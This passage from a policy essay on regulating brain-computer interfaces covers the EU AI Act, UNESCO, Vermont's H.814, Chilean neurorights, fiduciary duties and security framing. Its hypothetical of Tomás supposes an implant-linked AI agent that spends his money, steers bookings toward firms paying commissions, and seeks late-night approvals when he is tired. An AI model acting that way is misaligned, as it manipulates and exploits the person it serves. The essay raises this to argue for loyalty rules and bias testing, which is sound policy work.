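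Few binding laws deal with influence. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers only techniques that noticeably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that nudges its user towards a slightly more expensive brand of coffee would probably be legal.

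UNESCO's Recommendation covers more kinds of influence. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* lists proposals to ban marketing to people while they sleep and to restrict the use of neural data for nudging. Governments don't have to follow the Recommendation, but non-binding texts can lead to binding ones. For example, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

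As introduced, the Vermont General Assembly's H.814, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), would have barred manufacturers from letting a BCI bypass a person's conscious decisions without written consent for each category of action. Consent obtained by manipulating the person's brain would not have counted. Each violation could have cost a company $10,000.

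The House removed all this before passing the bill. In the version the governor signed in May 2026, the Vermont General Assembly recognised six rights, including freedom of thought and protection from manipulation of brain activity, but gave nobody a way to enforce them. One of the six is so loosely worded that it could mean a right to change someone else's decision about neurotechnology. An advisory council must recommend further protections by 15 January 2027.

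The EU's AI Act goes furthest in regulating the AI agent. It already requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It will also require high-risk systems, which would normally include AI that forms part of an implant, to be designed so that people can understand, override and stop them. These oversight rules assume that the overseer can form a judgement independently of the system, which may not be true of someone whose thinking partly runs on it.

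### An implant that gains an agent

Suppose that in 2028 Tomás, a retired teacher in Vermont, has an implant that the FDA approved for typing by thought. It records signals from his brain but doesn't send any. One night the manufacturer updates the app on his tablet, without changing the implant, and adds an AI agent that can answer his email, book his transport and spend up to $200 a week. The agent also uses the implant's signals to estimate when he is tired.

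If the laws of December 2026 still applied, the FDA would have to review any change to the decoder that could make it less safe or effective. The company might present the agent as a separate, non-medical function, but when a product combines functions, the FDA's policy is to consider how the other function affects the medical one. Its reviewers could therefore ask whether the agent slowed the decoder or blocked Tomás's command to stop, but they would have no obvious reason to ask whether it booked the cheapest taxi.

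Vermont's data law might not apply. A company usually comes under it by handling the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers in the state, or the personal data of 35,000. Vermont has about 650,000 residents, so about one in 215 would need the implant to reach the first threshold. Neuralink had far fewer than 3,000 recipients worldwide in late 2026. If the manufacturer also ran a popular chatbot, the chatbot's users would probably bring it over the threshold. Even then, an exemption for medical data might cover Tomás's recordings, because he got the implant through a hospital.

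If the law did apply, the company would need his specific agreement to use his brain data for the agent. It could probably show that it needed his decoded sentences to carry out his requests. The estimates of his tiredness would be harder to justify, particularly if the agent asked him to approve purchases late at night. But the law would restrict what the company did with the data, and it has no rule about how well the agent must behave.

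The FTC could act if the company deceived Tomás, for example by hiding that it earned a commission from the taxi firm. The case would be harder if the company disclosed the commission in small print. In Chile, he could go to court over his data as Girardi did, although the estimates of tiredness may or may not count. In the EU, the ban on manipulation would protect him if the agent talked him out of his savings, but probably not if it overcharged him for taxis. In China, the medical regulator would review changes to the device, and general rules for AI services would cover the agent.

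The original Vermont bill might have helped Tomás most. An agent that spends his money without asking arguably bypasses his conscious decisions, so the manufacturer would have needed his separate written consent for purchases, email and transport. But the bill described bypassing consciousness in terms of electrical or optical stimulation, which his implant doesn't deliver. It also defined a BCI as a device that works through brain activity only, so an implant he controlled partly with his eyes might not have qualified.

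Existing law would therefore protect Tomás fairly well from a dangerous implant and, in some places, from misuse of his recordings. It would give him little protection from an agent that was safe and legal but slightly disloyal. A short rule could close much of this gap by treating the addition of an agent to an implant as a new product. The company would then need fresh consent and evidence that the user could reliably stop the agent. Tomás could refuse the agent and keep his old typing software.

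### Neurorights

Supporters of "neurorights" want the law to recognise new human rights for the brain and mind, such as mental privacy and protection from unauthorised changes to one's personality. Chile's amendment and Vermont's list of six rights are examples. Supporters argue that lawmakers wrote older rights before anyone could record or alter brain activity directly, so courts may not apply those rights when someone does.

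Critics reply that people already have rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought, and that international law allows no exceptions to the freedom to hold one's own beliefs. Some Chilean lawyers think the Emotiv case was not really about neurorights, because it concerned personal data that a company had kept, which ordinary data law could have dealt with. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri) criticises both the constitutional change and the pending bill. Critics also worry that adding rights for each new technology makes existing rights look narrower than they are.

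A new right probably adds little by itself, as the critics say. Vermont recognises a right to protection from manipulation of brain activity, but Tomás couldn't use it to get a refund. Chile's version works better because its citizens can ask a court to protect a constitutional right, even against a private company. A country where citizens can't do this would gain more from setting specific duties for companies and giving someone the power to enforce them.

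### Fiduciary duties

Bhattacharjee and colleagues want AI that handles brain signals to be bound by fiduciary duties to its users, like those a doctor or lawyer has. They argue that ordinary privacy law mostly controls who sees the data and does little about a system that nudges people without their awareness or gradually changes how their brains respond. They point out that some consumer headbands already monitor brain activity during sleep and play sounds to influence it.

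Of the main proposals, this one deals most directly with Tomás's problem. A loyal agent wouldn't choose a taxi firm because it paid a commission. Inspectors could also test for this without access to his brain. They could send the agent 1,000 identical requests and offer its maker a commission from one firm on half of them. If the agent chose that firm 60% of the time with the commission and 40% without it, the maker would need to explain the difference.

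Other cases are harder. Suppose Tomás tells the agent to send his savings to a woman he has met online, who is almost certainly a fraud. To protect his interests, the agent would have to go against his wishes. Lawyers have long experience with clients who make foolish decisions, and their profession can discipline them if they handle it badly. An AI model can't be disciplined that way, so the duties would have to fall on the company, which also owes duties to shareholders who might want the commissions. Lawmakers could start by banning undisclosed payments and requiring agents to warn users before carrying out risky instructions, and leave the wider duty of care until they have more experience.

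### The interface as a security matter

Carter wants governments to treat brain interfaces as part of national security. The proposal rests on "cognitive sovereignty", the ability of a state or a person to protect brain processes from unauthorised outside influence. Carter examines Singapore, which regulates computer security and medicine carefully, and finds that its three main bodies of law each cover one part of the problem. The privacy law protects neural data mostly as a means of identifying someone. The device regulator looks for physical injury, and the cybersecurity agency protects networks and industrial equipment. An attacker who used a brain interface's feedback to make its user a little more reckless might not break any of these rules.

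Carter would close the gap by treating the connected human mind as critical infrastructure, like a power station. This has practical advantages for some people. If a grid operator used a BCI at work, for example, the government could require the supplier to report attacks, test updates and disclose where its chips came from.

However, the definition covers both the state and the individual, whose interests can conflict. A security agency protecting citizens from foreign influence on their thinking would have to decide what counts as such influence, and might want to inspect the signals. A government could easily describe a dissident's opinions as the product of an attack. Carter contrasts a market-driven American approach with a Chinese one that ties brain science closely to state security, and hopes democracies can avoid both extremes. They would be more likely to do so if they applied security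 rules to implants, servers and suppliers, and didn't classify anybody's mind as infrastructure.

### Therapy, enhancement and rules with a trigger

UNESCO and the Chinese guidelines both distinguish treatment from enhancement. UNESCO also wants governments to decide which kinds of enhancement are acceptable and to forbid direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves. Separate rules for treatment and enhancement would let patients get implants without waiting for lawmakers to decide what healthy people may do. They also fit how regulators judge risk, because brain surgery is easier to justify for someone who can't speak than for someone who wants to write faster.

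The line is hard to draw in practice, though. An implant that lets Tomás type at 75 words a minute restores something he has lost. If its next version lets him write at 300 words a minute with an agent's help, he is faster than any healthy typist, even though the hardware in his head is the same. American doctors may also use an approved device for purposes the FDA hasn't reviewed, so a healthy person might, without any new approval, get an implant intended for patients.

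Rules based on what a device does would be more practical. Lawmakers could pass a law now that requires a special review only when a company crosses a stated limit, such as giving a general-purpose AI write access to someone's brain or selling implants to healthy people. The law wouldn't delay any of today's speech implants. Governments also wouldn't have to write detailed rules for machines that don't exist yet, or begin the debate only after thousands of people depended on them.

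Companies would try to stay just short of the line, for example by selling an implant for mild forgetfulness, which most people over 50 could claim to have. Lawmakers might also choose the wrong lines, as they probably would have in 2017, so they would need to review the lines every few years.
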